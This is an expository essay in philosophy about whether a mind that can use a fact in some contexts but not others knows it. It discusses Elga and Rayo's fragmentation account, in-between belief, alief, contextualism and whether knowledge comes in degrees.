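# Degrees of knowledge: when a mind uses a fact in some contexts and not in others

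## The question and the ideas it needs

A person, an animal or a machine may use a fact to answer one question or carry out one action, but fail to use it for another that requires the same fact. It is then unclear whether that mind knows the fact. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge, has mostly treated knowing a fact as all or nothing, but if "yes" and "no" both seem wrong, it is unclear how else to describe the mind's condition.

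The philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) give an example in *Fragmentation and information access*. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. But when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he says he knows it and can't come up with it. He could redirect a stray letter with her name on it, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

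Does Jack know who lives in 23-H? It is reasonable to say yes, because he has the fact in memory, can produce it without looking anything up, and says he knows it. But he cannot answer the question "who lives in 23-H?", so it is also reasonable to say no. It is hard to make sense of the answer "partly", because he is not missing half of the name. Another answer is that he knows it for some purposes and not for others. Elga and Rayo take this view, and they propose listing these purposes in a table, with the information available for each.

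Elga and Rayo start by distinguishing between possessing information and having access to it. In the early 1980s, before anyone could search telephone numbers online, computer hackers prized the reverse phone book, which has the same listings as the ordinary book but orders them by number instead of by name. A hacker who wants to know who has the number 545-3899 can find out in seconds with the reverse book but would have to read through hundreds of pages of the ordinary one. Both books contain the information, but it is accessible, which for Elga and Rayo means immediately available, only in the reverse book. Jack is like someone with the ordinary book, except that he is looking up an apartment instead of a telephone number. He might find the answer by going through every name he has heard in the building until one sounded right, but he can answer the other question without such a search.

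A context of use is a question, task or situation in which a mind could use a fact. Elga and Rayo call this an "elicitation condition". Jack has access to the fact about 23-H in one context of use but not in another.

### Knowing that something is the case

This report concerns propositional knowledge, which English usually expresses with a "that" clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes it from acquaintance, as when Susan knows Alyssa. Philosophers still debate how it relates to knowing how to do something, as when Susan knows how to ride a bicycle. They treat propositional knowledge as a relation between a knower and a proposition, which is what a sentence states and can be true or false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the knower is Zoe and the proposition is what the sentence "there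 is a hen in the yard" expresses.

Jack's two questions have the same full answer, that the person in apartment 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, even though the questions look different. So we can't explain his case by saying that he knows one fact but not a second, similar one.

A long tradition in epistemology analyses propositional knowledge as justified true belief. On this view, Zoe knows there is a hen in the yard if she believes there is one, has good grounds for believing it, and is right.

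Truth is the least disputed of these requirements. If Zoe was certain of the hen and the yard turns out to be empty, we say that she only thought she knew. Part of the reason is that crediting someone with knowledge often licenses acting on what they say, as Mattey (2015) points out in *Contemporary Epistemology II*, a set of course notes. The notes draw on J. L. Austin, who compared "I know" to a promise, because the speaker gives his or her word. If one traveller tells another that he knows when a flight leaves, and the second relies on him and misses it, the first is open to blame in a way that he would not have been had he said "I think". Such an assurance would be worth little if people could know things that were false. Mattey rightly adds that the comparison with promising does not by itself settle when a sentence about knowledge is true. It explains only why people would want a word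 that requires truth.

In this literature, by contrast, "information" can be false, and Elga and Rayo use the word this way. A man who has misread a door plate has false information about who lives there. He can use it to decide where to deliver letters, but he does not know who lives there.

Requiring justification rules out lucky guesses, but not every kind of luck. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief and an ordinary reason for it, but most philosophers deny that this is knowledge. Since Edmund Gettier published cases of this type in 1963, philosophers have disagreed about what else knowledge requires.

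Jack's case does not depend on how that dispute ends. We can suppose that Beatrice told him her apartment number herself, that he has no reason to doubt her, and that whatever further condition one favours also holds. None of this changes between the two questions, so the difference must lie in his belief or in something that the traditional analysis leaves out.

### Belief and credence

There are two common pictures of what a belief is, and they pull apart over Jack.

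On one of them, a belief is a representation stored in memory, like a sentence in a file, which the mind can consult when it reasons or acts. Whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H then depends on whether that representation is in his memory. It seems to be, since he readily produces it when he hears her name. So on this view he believes it, and he has trouble with the other question because he fails to retrieve it.

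On the other picture, a belief is a set of dispositions, or tendencies to do, say or feel certain things in certain circumstances. Elga and Rayo adopt a version from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who describes them as tendencies to act and react "in patterns that ordinary people would regard as characteristic" of the belief. Someone who believes that the milk is sour will leave it out of the coffee, warn a guest, and be surprised if it tastes fine. Jack has several of the tendencies that go with believing that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, but he lacks at least one that most people would expect. On this view, it is a matter of judgement whether he has enough of them to count as believing it.

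The storage picture has trouble with the many things people seem to believe but have never stored, for instance that no hens live on the Moon. Most readers will have agreed with that at once, without having an entry for it. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh: a customer who only wants a book quickly does not care whether the seller keeps it in a warehouse or prints it to order. Someone who wants to predict behaviour may likewise not care whether a mind had a fact stored or worked it out on the spot. The dispositional picture handles such beliefs easily, but it explains little. We can use it to record that Jack answers one question and not the other, but we have to look at how his memory works to explain why. Elga and Rayo accept this limit. They deliberately describe a mind in a way that is neutral about its machinery, and they offer the dispositional account of belief as a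 useful heuristic because they think the relation between belief and access is too messy for any simple principle.

Belief is also a coarse notion because people are more sure of some things than of others. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence, and usually represent it by a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person whose credence in rain tomorrow is 1/3 will, roughly, pay up to a third of a pound for a ticket worth a pound if it rains. Elga and Rayo treat credences as dispositions too, so a person can have this credence without having a mental sentence about rain with "1/3" written next to it.

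Putting numbers on belief does not by itself solve the problem. The usual model assigns each proposition a single number at a time, whatever the person is using it for. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with a chess player who fails to notice that a move allows an easy checkmate, even though it follows from the rules and the position on the board, both of which the player knows. One proposal is that the player gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. Schwarz asks whether that would be a situation in which the opponent's bishop cannot move, or one in which its attack is no threat. He finds no answer plausible, and none would capture the player's mistake, which was a failure to access known information rather than ignorance. Jack also seems to have failed to access what he knows, rather than to have thought some other name might be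 right.

### Evidence, confidence and strictness

Talk of knowing something "more or less" often refers to matters quite different from access, and these are easy to run together with it.

One is the strength of the evidence. In an example that Mattey adapts from the epistemologist Stewart Cohen, Parker remembers leaving his car in its usual, fairly secure place an hour ago. That is good evidence that the car is still there, though seeing it from the window would be better evidence. Jack's evidence about his neighbour could also be stronger or weaker, but it is the same whichever of the two questions he faces, so its strength cannot explain the difference between the two cases.

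People can also differ in how confident they are of a fact. Suppose Jack's wife only vaguely remembers meeting Beatrice Ogden and would put the chance that Ogden lives in 23-H at about 70 per cent. She gives the same estimate whether she is given the name or the number, so her confidence is partial but her access to the fact doesn't depend on the cue. Jack's access does depend on the cue, but when he recalls the fact, he has no doubt of it.

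The last of these matters, which has the largest literature, is how strict a standard the speaker applies when saying "she knows". Two people may agree on every detail of Parker's evidence and still disagree on whether he knows where his car is. One is satisfied with the evidence, while the other objects that Parker cannot rule out a theft within the past hour. According to contextualism about the word "know", the standard a person must meet to count as knowing varies with the speaker's context, so both people may be speaking the truth. Similarly, a tree can be tall by the standards of a suburban street but not by those of giant sequoias.

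Contextualism has support beyond this comparison. A visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal in an enclosure marked as the home of the zebras, and most people would say she knows it is a zebra. Yet she has not ruled out that it is a skilfully painted mule, and it seems she cannot know it is a zebra without knowing it is not a painted mule. Fred Dretske accepted the odd result that she knows the first but not the second. Cohen avoids this result by holding that merely mentioning trickery raises the standard for knowledge. She knows that the animal is a zebra by the everyday standard, but does not know that it is not a mule by the stricter one. Nobody has to accept Dretske's combination under a single standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* reports that contextualists claim both to resolve sceptical puzzles of this kind and to fit the way people ordinarily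 talk about knowledge.

Their opponents, the invariantists, hold that one standard applies throughout, so one of the two people arguing about Parker is wrong. They can cite how people retract claims. Someone who said "I am sleepy" last night does not retract it on waking refreshed, because it was true at the time. But once someone has mentioned car thieves, Parker is inclined to say that he did not know a moment ago either, rather than that he knew by the standard then in force. Some invariantists include the knower's own stakes in the single standard. On their view, a man can stop knowing a plane's departure time because a phone call has made it urgent for him to catch the plane, even though he has learned nothing new about the flight.

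Whichever side is right, Jack's case is different. He answers one question and fails the other even when the speaker, the strictness and the stakes stay the same. If the speaker became as strict as a sceptic, the pattern in Jack's answers would not change, only what the speaker is willing to call it. The word "context" also has two meanings here. For contextualists it usually means the situation of the person who is talking about knowledge, whereas a context of use is a situation of the person whose knowledge is in question. A contextualist could perhaps extend the theory so that "Jack knows who lives in 23-H" is true in a conversation about letters and false in one about greetings. That may be a sensible account of the word "knows", but it would first need a description of what Jack can do with the fact and when.

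### Information and the capacity to use it

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2012), in *Intellectualism and the objects of knowledge*, describes knowledge as information plus the capacity to use it in guiding action, which leaves room for a mind to use a fact in some contexts and not in others. Intellectualism is the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. A familiar objection is that someone can read two manuals on skiing and still be unable to ski. Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowing how and knowing that might be which sort of action the information is available for. The reader of the manuals can use the information to answer questions about turning and stopping, but not to turn and stop.

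Piccinini and Hetherington defend a similar but more detailed view in *Knowing that as knowing how* (2024). On this view, to know a fact is to know how to represent it, how to ground that representation in the fact, how to store traces of it, and how to use it to guide action "when needed". They tie this to the nervous system, which controls an organism by building internal models of its surroundings. Stalnaker's shorter formula is not tied to the nervous system, so it leaves open what sort of thing could satisfy it.

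Jack has the information about who lives in 23-H, and if knowledge were only a matter of having information, that would be enough. But the capacity to use a fact can extend to some contexts and not others, just as someone who can swim in a heated pool may be unable to swim in a cold sea. Jack meets the weak requirement that he be able to use the fact for some action or other. Hardly anyone would know anything if knowledge required being able to use a fact for every action to which it is relevant. The building's caretaker has no more information than Jack about who lives in 23-H, but can use it in more contexts, supplying the name from the number and the number from the name, even while thinking about something else.

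## Why a plain yes or no fails

Elga and Rayo base an argument on how Jack would complete two sentences. The first is missing the apartment number ("The person in apartment ___ is named 'Beatrice Ogden'"), and the second is missing the name ("The person in apartment 23-H is named '___'"). Each sentence contains the answer to the other, so Jack would have to see them separately. He would complete the first correctly but fail to complete the second.

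Elga and Rayo state the argument in terms of what Jack believes. Put in terms of knowledge, it runs as follows:

1. A good description of what someone knows should let us predict which questions he can answer, provided he wants to answer them.
2. From "Jack knows that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden" we would predict that he can complete both sentences.
3. From "Jack does not know this" we would predict that he can complete neither.
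4. Jack can complete one and not the other.

So neither description is good enough, but one of them may still be true. It would just leave out what we wanted to find out by asking, and the best defences of a plain yes or no rely on this possibility. But it is reasonable to want an answer that helps us predict what a person can do. People usually ask whether a neighbour knows who lives in an apartment because they have a letter to deliver or a bell to ring, and they want to know whether the neighbour can help.

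### Repairs that keep a single description

Replacing the yes or no with a degree of confidence doesn't work either, as Egan shows in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. Lucille, asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, hesitates and says she doesn't know. If she had been asked whether the name was Gretl, she would have said "Yes, of course." If she was very confident of "Gretl" before anyone asked, she should have been able to answer the first question, and if her confidence was spread thinly over many names, she shouldn't have been so sure about the second. Middling confidence explains neither answer, since someone half sure of "Gretl" would offer it as a guess to the first question and say "I think so" to the second. She is probably not just following a hint in the second question, because a person doing that would also agree to a wrong name, and people who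 recognise the right name in this way can usually reject wrong ones.

Jack is not undecided either, since he is not weighing one possible tenant of 23-H against another. Nor does he believe both the claim and its denial, since he has no tendency to place anyone else in the apartment. That description suits people who act on conflicting information, and Elga and Rayo test it on a witness to a crime. From a line-up, she confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces. With a police sketch artist, she just as confidently produces a fat, beardless one. If we say she thinks the man had a beard, we can't explain the sketch, and if we say she thinks he had none, we can't explain her choices in the line-up. Calling her unsure explains neither, because she does not waver in either task. We might call her confused, or say she believes both that he was bearded and that he was beardless.

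Suppose a second witness picks beardless men from line-ups but sketches a bearded man. He is as confused as the first witness about the same question and has the same pair of contradictory beliefs, yet the two will pick out different suspects. A detective who recorded only that both witnesses were confused would leave out this difference.

Egan makes a related point about a mistake that the philosopher David Lewis reported. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. A list of all three beliefs is inconsistent, and it is hard to say how someone would act if he took Princeton to have an impossible layout. As Egan fills in the story, Lewis points north according to one consistent map on the street and another on the train, rather than choosing directions at random or giving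 up. A counterpart who used the same two maps the other way round would have the same inconsistent list of beliefs but would point in different directions.

A cleverer repair replaces Jack's one fact with two. Perhaps he believes that "23-H" correctly completes one sentence, but does not believe that "Beatrice Ogden" correctly completes the other. This gives the right predictions. Elga and Rayo reply that each of these beliefs now specifies the question for which Jack can use it. They call this indexing, which means describing the information in a mind relative to the conditions in which the mind can use it. They accept that others may index differently, but doubt that anyone can account for Jack without indexing.

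Indexing also returns, though less obviously, if we say that the belief comes and goes. On this proposal, Jack has no belief about 23-H while he waits for the lift. He acquires one if somebody mentions Beatrice Ogden, but not if somebody mentions the apartment. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack, before anyone speaks, explains why he can answer one of the questions so quickly. If nothing does, his memories are not part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. If something does, we have to describe it as a readiness to recall the fact when given the name but not when given the number.

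Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* gives the most careful defence of the idea of changing belief. He argues that a person's confidence in a claim always depends on what else they take to be the case. He writes D<sub>S</sub>(p | b) for person S's confidence in a claim p, given background information b. A person has one such value for each body of background information, but only the value for their present information is active. Rowbottom is now confident that the Earth will survive the next decade, but it is also true of him now that he would lose this confidence if he learned that a Moon-sized asteroid was approaching. The values can also change with mood. In an example from Schwitzgebel, Antonio feels certain at the birth of a child that God is involved, but finds the idea foolish when the church gossips have invaded his house.

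Rowbottom claims only that such shifts may explain some cases. Antonio's is a good candidate, but Jack's is not. Hearing "23-H" gives Jack no evidence that Ogden lives elsewhere, and when people say "I know this, don't tell me", it is not because their confidence has collapsed. More generally, if Jack has a whole set of conditional values before anyone speaks, this does explain his quick answer, but we are again pairing conditions with states of mind.

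In an earlier paper, *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) suggested that a person might keep a memory but lose the belief, because they can no longer reach the memory. Elga and Rayo consider a similar proposal, on which a memory becomes a belief only when the person recalls it. On this view, Jack has the memory all along and gains the belief when he hears the name. But to predict his answers, we still need to say which memories he can recall under which conditions. If knowing requires believing, the proposal also has the awkward consequence that most people know only a handful of facts at any moment, and that a doctor stops knowing medicine when she falls asleep.

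### Knowing a fact and still having to find it

Jack has a poor memory for his neighbour's name, so his case may show only what happens when memory is weak. Elga and Rayo have another example that avoids this doubt. Is there an English word that ends in the letters "MT"?

"Dreamt" is an English word that ends in "MT". Most readers will have known for years that it is a word and how to spell it. If someone had told them about its ending before posing the puzzle, they could fairly have replied that they already knew. Yet many people find the puzzle hard. Elga and Rayo use the term "metapuzzle" for the question of why the puzzle is not trivial for someone who already has the information that solves it.

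On their account, solving it lets the solver use information they already had for a new purpose, answering this question, and adds no new information. A competent speaker can quickly go from the word to its last two letters but not from the letters to the word, and Jack's difficulty is of the same kind.

Someone might object that people know how to spell "dreamt" without having noticed how it ends, so they learn a new fact when they find the answer. Elga and Rayo doubt this, though they do not argue the point in the paper. Even if the objection is right, anyone given the word can immediately infer its last two letters from the spelling. Finding the word takes time. So we still need to explain why a person who knew the word and its spelling could not use them to answer the question. If having to discover something implied not knowing it, we would have to deny that people know how to spell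 words whenever they are slow at puzzles like this one.

People can fail to access a fact when they act, as well as when they answer questions. Egan describes a friend from graduate school whose television went dark when the power to the house failed during a thunderstorm. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs, and tried to turn on the computer. It seems absurd to say that the friend did not know the computer needed electricity. The friend's reaction was to slap their forehead and look round to see if anyone had noticed, which supports this, because someone who did not know would have been puzzled rather than embarrassed. But if we say only that the friend knew, we cannot explain why the friend deliberately went upstairs to use the computer.

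### Juliet and in-between belief

In the cases so far, a person fails to use information in some contexts. Schwitzgebel is interested in people whose sincere opinions and spontaneous reactions conflict across much of their lives. His best-known example, from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and defends it sincerely and often. But on the first day of term the black students in her class never look bright to her. An insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white or Asian student, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

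According to Schwitzgebel, it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are intellectually equal or that she doesn't. He had introduced the idea of an "in-between state of belief" for such people in *In-Between Believing* (2001). Juliet has many of the dispositions that go with believing in equality and lacks many others. To describe her carefully, we have to say which ones she has.

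Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to his computer, which is stable except when he has recently run a print job. It counts as stable if his son wants to play games on it during a flight, but not if a friend wants to print dissertation chapters from it. If neither purpose is in view, the best answer is to describe when it tends to crash. Similarly, we can say that Juliet believes in equality to someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate. But a black student advising another about whether to take her class could reasonably say that she does not.

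Schwitzgebel's view does not require beliefs to be dispositions. If a belief is a stored representation that plays a certain role in reasoning and action, the representation may play only part of that role. He grants that talk of sentences in a "belief box" suggests that each sentence must be either in or out, but he attributes this to the metaphor rather than the theory.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007) offers a way to keep a plain "yes" when behaviour conflicts with sincere opinion. It starts from the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass platform some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who walk onto it believe that it will hold, or they would stay off it, but many still tremble and hesitate. Gendler says that they "alieve" something else, roughly that they are high up, in danger, and should get off. An alief is a mental state that links a representation, a feeling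 and a readiness to act. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers it by association.

Gendler distinguishes this from doubt and from forgetting. She once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet in another state, and while she was still explaining this, she started looking in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She had the fact in mind and was not checking in case the wallet was there. She also cites an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, in which participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from one container into two bottles. The participants then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Many were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle. They are unlikely to have thought it contained cyanide, since they had seen the sugar go in and had chosen that bottle for the "not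 poison" label themselves.

On this view, Juliet believes in racial equality and merely has racist aliefs. Gendler separates the two states mainly because beliefs respond to evidence, whereas aliefs change with habit. Schwitzgebel answers that the division is much less sharp. When he starts to use a new car park, he may walk the new way at once, without further thought. Many liberals, on the other hand, would be slow to give up their opinions about racial equality if good evidence against them appeared. Juliet's bias also affects her judgements, not just her feelings and reflexes, as when she judges one applicant less able than another.

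Schwitzgebel's answer is persuasive for Juliet, but he doesn't apply it to the Skywalk. He accepts that a person who trembles on a glass floor still believes the floor is solid, because the trembling is a narrow exception with an obvious excuse. *Alief or belief?* also proposes deciding case by case, so someone with a phobia of heights might need a different analysis from a visitor who merely hesitates. Kwong (2012) goes further in *Resisting Aliefs*, arguing that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of the cases for which Gendler introduced the term "alief". Even if aliefs exist, they don't explain Jack's case. An alief could explain why he acted against what he knows, but when he faces the second question he has no competing response and simply can't come up with the name.

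One could instead conclude that Juliet believes the races are unequal and only says otherwise. If Schwitzgebel had to choose, he would pick this verdict over the egalitarian one, because it fits better with how she treats people from day to day. But it leaves out her considered assessment of the evidence, which is surely part of what she believes.

Or perhaps Juliet has both beliefs. Her mind stores one representation that the races are equal, which she draws on when she argues, and another that they are not, which she draws on when she forms a quick impression of a student. This improves on a bare list of dispositions by suggesting a mechanism, since the two representations can coexist if nothing brings them together. Schwitzgebel replies that having a representation somewhere in the mind is not enough for belief, since the early stages of the visual system contain representations that nobody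 would say a person believes. He thinks belief requires wider integration, and neither of Juliet's representations has much of it. A defender of stored beliefs could reasonably reject this requirement and leave psychologists to find out what Juliet has stored. But "she believes both" has the same fault as "confused" had for the witnesses. To predict what she will do, we have to add which belief guides her in which situations, and we could describe those situations without calling either representation a belief.

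Rowbottom suggests that Juliet's confidence in racial equality rises and falls with the company she is in. Schwitzgebel's best case against him is one in which Juliet marks a black student's essay defending racial equality. She agrees with its conclusion and, at the same moment, gives the essay less credit than it deserves. Rowbottom replies that people can be wrong about how confident they are, and that very fast changes in confidence would be hard to tell apart from a mixed state. These replies keep his explanation possible but give us little reason to prefer it.

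### Two defences of the plain verdict

A defender of the plain verdict can accept everything about Jack's behaviour and deny that it is evidence against his knowing who lives in 23-H. On this view, Jack knows but sometimes fails to retrieve the fact, which is a failure of performance, like a good pianist's wrong note. This challenges the second step of the argument, because if Jack knows, we should predict only that he will succeed if nothing gets in the way.

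The defender is right that we need some such allowance. Gilbert Ryle observed that people who believe ice is dangerously thin will, among other things, warn other skaters. But a man who keeps quiet because he would enjoy seeing them fall in believes it as firmly as anyone. In his 2007 paper, Rowbottom points out that anyone can forget a neighbour's name if he is drunk enough. If failing in even one situation made a belief in-between, every belief would be in-between, and by the same reasoning nobody would plainly know anything.

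Schwitzgebel agrees that some failures do not count, and he accepts the defender's verdict in a case much like Jack's. Ben reads an email announcing that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. On each of the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge anyway, and he also forgets to allow extra time for the journey. Schwitzgebel would say that Ben knows throughout that the bridge is closed, although his belief is only in-between, because he thinks knowledge requires a capacity and belief requires a tendency. Most epistemologists would reject this separation of knowledge from belief, but it shows that someone can oppose a plain yes or no about belief and still accept one about knowledge.

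These excuses must have limits, because if we could explain away every failure, we could credit anyone with any knowledge we liked. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. By that rule, drunkenness is a good excuse, since we can still rely on what people know when they are sober. Jack's excuse is weaker. He is sober, awake and trying to answer, and he fails only because the question gives him the apartment number and asks for the name, which is an ordinary way to test whether someone knows who lives there.

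Even if we accept the excuse, we learn very little from the verdict. Imagine another neighbour, Tom, who has the opposite difficulty to Jack. He gives the name at once when he hears the number, but cannot give the number when he hears the name. The defender has to say that both men know the fact and that both have trouble retrieving it. This may well be true, but only Tom can greet Beatrice Ogden by name through her door, and only Jack can redirect her letters. The appeal to performance therefore defends the sentence "Jack knows" without giving us a description from which we can predict what he will do.

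The other defence is that a distinction can hold even when its boundary is vague. Nobody can say exactly how tall a man must be to count as tall, but plenty of men are clearly tall or clearly short. Likewise, some people clearly know who lives in 23-H and others clearly do not, so a few hard cases are no reason to give up the distinction.

Much of this is correct, and Schwitzgebel also wants to keep the distinction. The clearest hard cases involve forgetting. Rowbottom discusses Schwitzgebel's example of Konstantin, who lived across the hall from him when he was a first-year student. Schwitzgebel was certain of Konstantin's surname then, but at eighty he will not remember Konstantin at all. At some points in between, he will sometimes recall the name and sometimes not, and it would be odd to pick a moment at which the belief vanished. Learning raises the same problem. *Gradual Belief Change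 in Children* (Schwitzgebel, 1999) argues that major advances in a child's thinking are unlikely to happen in an instant, so there must often be a period in which the child neither fully understands nor simply fails to understand.

In-between cases are compatible with ordinary logic, on which every statement is true or false. We could decide that "believes" applies only to the clear cases. "Juliet believes that the races are equal" would then be false, and so would "Juliet believes that they are unequal", but it would be true that she is in between. Schwitzgebel offers this translation to readers who want to keep two truth values, but warns that the line between clear and in-between cases will be vague too. We could do the same for "knows", so a defender of yes-or-no answers can always have one. To draw the line, the defender has to decide which patterns of success and failure count as knowing.

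The comparison with height fails for a different reason. All men of five foot eleven are alike in height, so the measurement can replace the word "tall" with no loss. Cases of belief vary along many dimensions at once, so Schwitzgebel thinks a single number is often inadequate. Jack and Tom each complete one sentence out of two, and would get the same score on a scale that counted successes. But a postman with a letter for Beatrice Ogden should ask Jack, and a visitor outside 23-H who wants to know who lives there should ask Tom.

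## What the word "know" allows: degrees, and knowledge without belief

Most epistemologists would deny that anyone can know a fact to a degree. Philosophers call this view absolutism and the opposing one gradualism. A gradualist could say that Jack knows to some degree who lives in 23-H, which is appealing if neither "yes" nor "no" describes him well. Much of the argument between absolutists and gradualists is about language, because English speakers do not normally say that someone slightly knows a fact.

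### The case for all or nothing

In 1949 Gilbert Ryle wrote that we never speak of a person as having "partial knowledge of a fact or truth". Jack may know who lives in half of the apartments in his building, but for any one apartment, Ryle would say, he either knows or does not. Ryle thought a person could be "part-trained" in a skill, because training takes time, but not "part-informed" of a fact, because telling someone a fact takes only a moment. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because learning a fact about quantum mechanics can take far longer than learning to wink, as Kavaz (2023) points out in *Degrees of Knowledge*.

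Fred Dretske thought that factual knowledge, like pregnancy, is "an all or nothing affair". If two people know that today is Friday, he thought it made no sense to say that one of them knows it better. He accepted, though, that one person can know a city or a subject better than another does.

Absolutists usually explain this with a threshold. Once a true belief has enough justification to count as knowledge, further evidence improves the person's position but not the knowledge itself. Hetherington (2005) objects in *Knowing (How It Is) That P* that this only describes what knowledge would be like if absolutism were true, and gives no reason to think absolutism is true.

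Jason Stanley argued in *Knowledge Ascriptions and Gradability* (2005) that "know" is not gradable, meaning that it doesn't allow more and less. The two standard tests for gradability are whether a word combines with degree modifiers such as "somewhat", "fairly" and "very", and whether it can appear in comparisons. "Tall" passes both, since Lucy can be very tall, or taller than John. "Regret" is a fairer comparison with "know" because it is also a verb that takes a "that" clause, and it passes both tests too. Lucy can very much regret that she left school, and she can regret this more than she regrets that she left home. But nobody says that Lucy "slightly knows" that smoking causes cancer, or that she knows that it's raining more than she knows that it's hailing.

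Contextualists had compared "know" with "tall". Stanley objected that someone can be tall but not really tall, whereas it is odd to say that John knows the bank is open but doesn't really know it. Kavaz replies that most listeners would understand the sentence about John to mean that he has the ordinary reasons for thinking the bank is open but hasn't made sure that nothing unusual has closed it. Even if they would, the sentence then seems to contrast a lax standard for knowing with a strict one, rather than a little knowledge with a lot.

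### Knowing well

People say that Lucy knows "very well" or "full well" that smoking causes cancer. Stanley takes these phrases to add only emphasis, although they seem to break this pattern by describing a high degree of knowledge. Similarly, someone who says that 2 is very much an even number does not mean that it is more even than 4.

Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of "knows"*, replies that "very well" cannot normally be used for that kind of emphasis, because nobody says that the exit is "very well on the left". Similarly, a French speaker can use *bien* ("well") merely to confirm something, as in *2 est bien un nombre pair* ("2 is indeed an even number"), but cannot use *très bien* ("very well") for this. Yet *il sait très bien qu'elle est partie* ("he knows very well that she left") is good French. Dutant also collected comparisons that people had written. One sports reporter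 wrote that a baseball pitcher "knows even better than Norton", another pitcher, how much durability matters. The word "even" suggests that both men know it.

Many other comparisons of this kind sound wrong. *Graded Propositional Knowledge* gives the example "Sean knows that Obama is President better than Meredith does", an updated version of one of Stanley's. The non-philosophers Stanley consulted also rejected such sentences. The article accepts that the sentence is unnatural but denies that this counts against degrees of knowledge. Dutant's plausible explanation is that some facts leave little room for anyone to know them better. Working in the White House does not improve anyone's knowledge of who is president, whereas twenty years of coaching women's basketball might improve someone's knowledge that the sport has come a long way.

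Even so, Dutant does not conclude that knowledge comes in degrees. He distinguishes having more of a thing from having a better instance of it. A thesis can be half written, but it is "written", without qualification, only when it is complete. "Well written" describes the quality of the writing, which is a separate scale from how complete it is. Similarly, Dutant thinks "knows well" places a person on a scale of evidence and applies only to someone who already knows.

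He illustrates this by comparing an astronomer with a layman. Suppose that the solar system counts as big if it is larger than *k*. The layman knows that it is at least size *m*, which is larger than *k*, and the astronomer knows that it is at least size *n*, which is larger than *m*. Both know that the solar system is big, but the astronomer can derive this from every fact the layman can derive it from, and from others. So she knows it better, although she does not have more knowledge of that one fact.

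Silva and Siscoe, in *Awareness by Degree*, are not sure there is even a scale of quality. An article can be somewhat well written or badly written, but we don't say that Lucy knows "somewhat well" or "badly" that smoking causes cancer. Saying that she knows it but doesn't know it well also sounds close to a contradiction. They think Stanley may therefore be right about emphasis. Dutant accepts that "doesn't know very well that" is bad English, but notes that people do say others "might not know as well as this audience" that something is so. He seems to be right that some of these phrases compare people who both know, though it is less clear in what respect.

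Better evidence is only one candidate for what makes one person know a fact better than another. Dutant first describes his examples as crediting a person with knowledge that is more robust, involves deeper understanding, is "more readily applied to particular cases", or better leads to action. Silva and Siscoe similarly suggest that if we say Lucy knows better than most that smoking causes cancer, because she has had cancer herself, we may mean that her evidence is more immediately available to her. This is close to what Elga and Rayo call access. It would be fairly natural to say that the caretaker knows who lives in 23-H better than Jack does, even if the two men have the same evidence.

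Dutant doubts that being moved to act on a fact makes someone's knowledge of it better as knowledge. But if knowledge is information plus the capacity to use it, as Stalnaker proposed, a wider capacity might well make the knowledge better. We can't tell from the grammar of "knows well" which of them is right.

### Arguments for degrees of knowledge

Hetherington starts by asking whether he knows how it is that he has two hands. He knows something about it, but not how the tendons and veins are arranged. A surgeon would know more. Knowing how it is that something is so therefore comes in degrees, depending on how many aspects of it a person knows.

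He then connects this with knowing that he has two hands. Anyone who knows that something is so knows at least a little about how it is so, because the bare fact that it is so is one of the aspects. For the same reason, anyone who has even a little of the second kind of knowledge has the first. Writing *p* for any fact, he gets the following equivalence:

> A person knows that *p* if and only if there is some degree *d* to which he or she knows how it is that *p*.

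Hetherington concludes that knowing that *p* is just knowing, to some degree, how it is that *p*. On this view, studying anatomy for ten years would improve his knowledge that he has two hands.

An absolutist should reject the last step. Being a parent means having some number of children, but a father of six is not a parent to a higher degree than a father of one. Likewise, the surgeon may know many more facts about hands without knowing to a higher degree that she has two. Silva and Siscoe cite a similar reply by George Pappas, about a person who can prove Pythagoras's theorem and another who merely knows that it is true. The first person's knowledge may be firmer, but it is not a greater degree of knowledge.

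Hetherington can answer that his view is simpler because it treats knowledge of facts like knowledge of people, of topics, and of how and why things happen, all of which we already grade. This simplicity is a reason to hope that the identity holds, but it does not fill the gap in the argument.

His gradualism is also closer to absolutism than it sounds. On his account, even the lowest degree counts as knowing, so there are no degrees between ignorance and knowledge. Jack would get a higher grade for knowing when Beatrice Ogden moved in or who owns her apartment, but he could learn all of this and still fail to come up with her name at the door.

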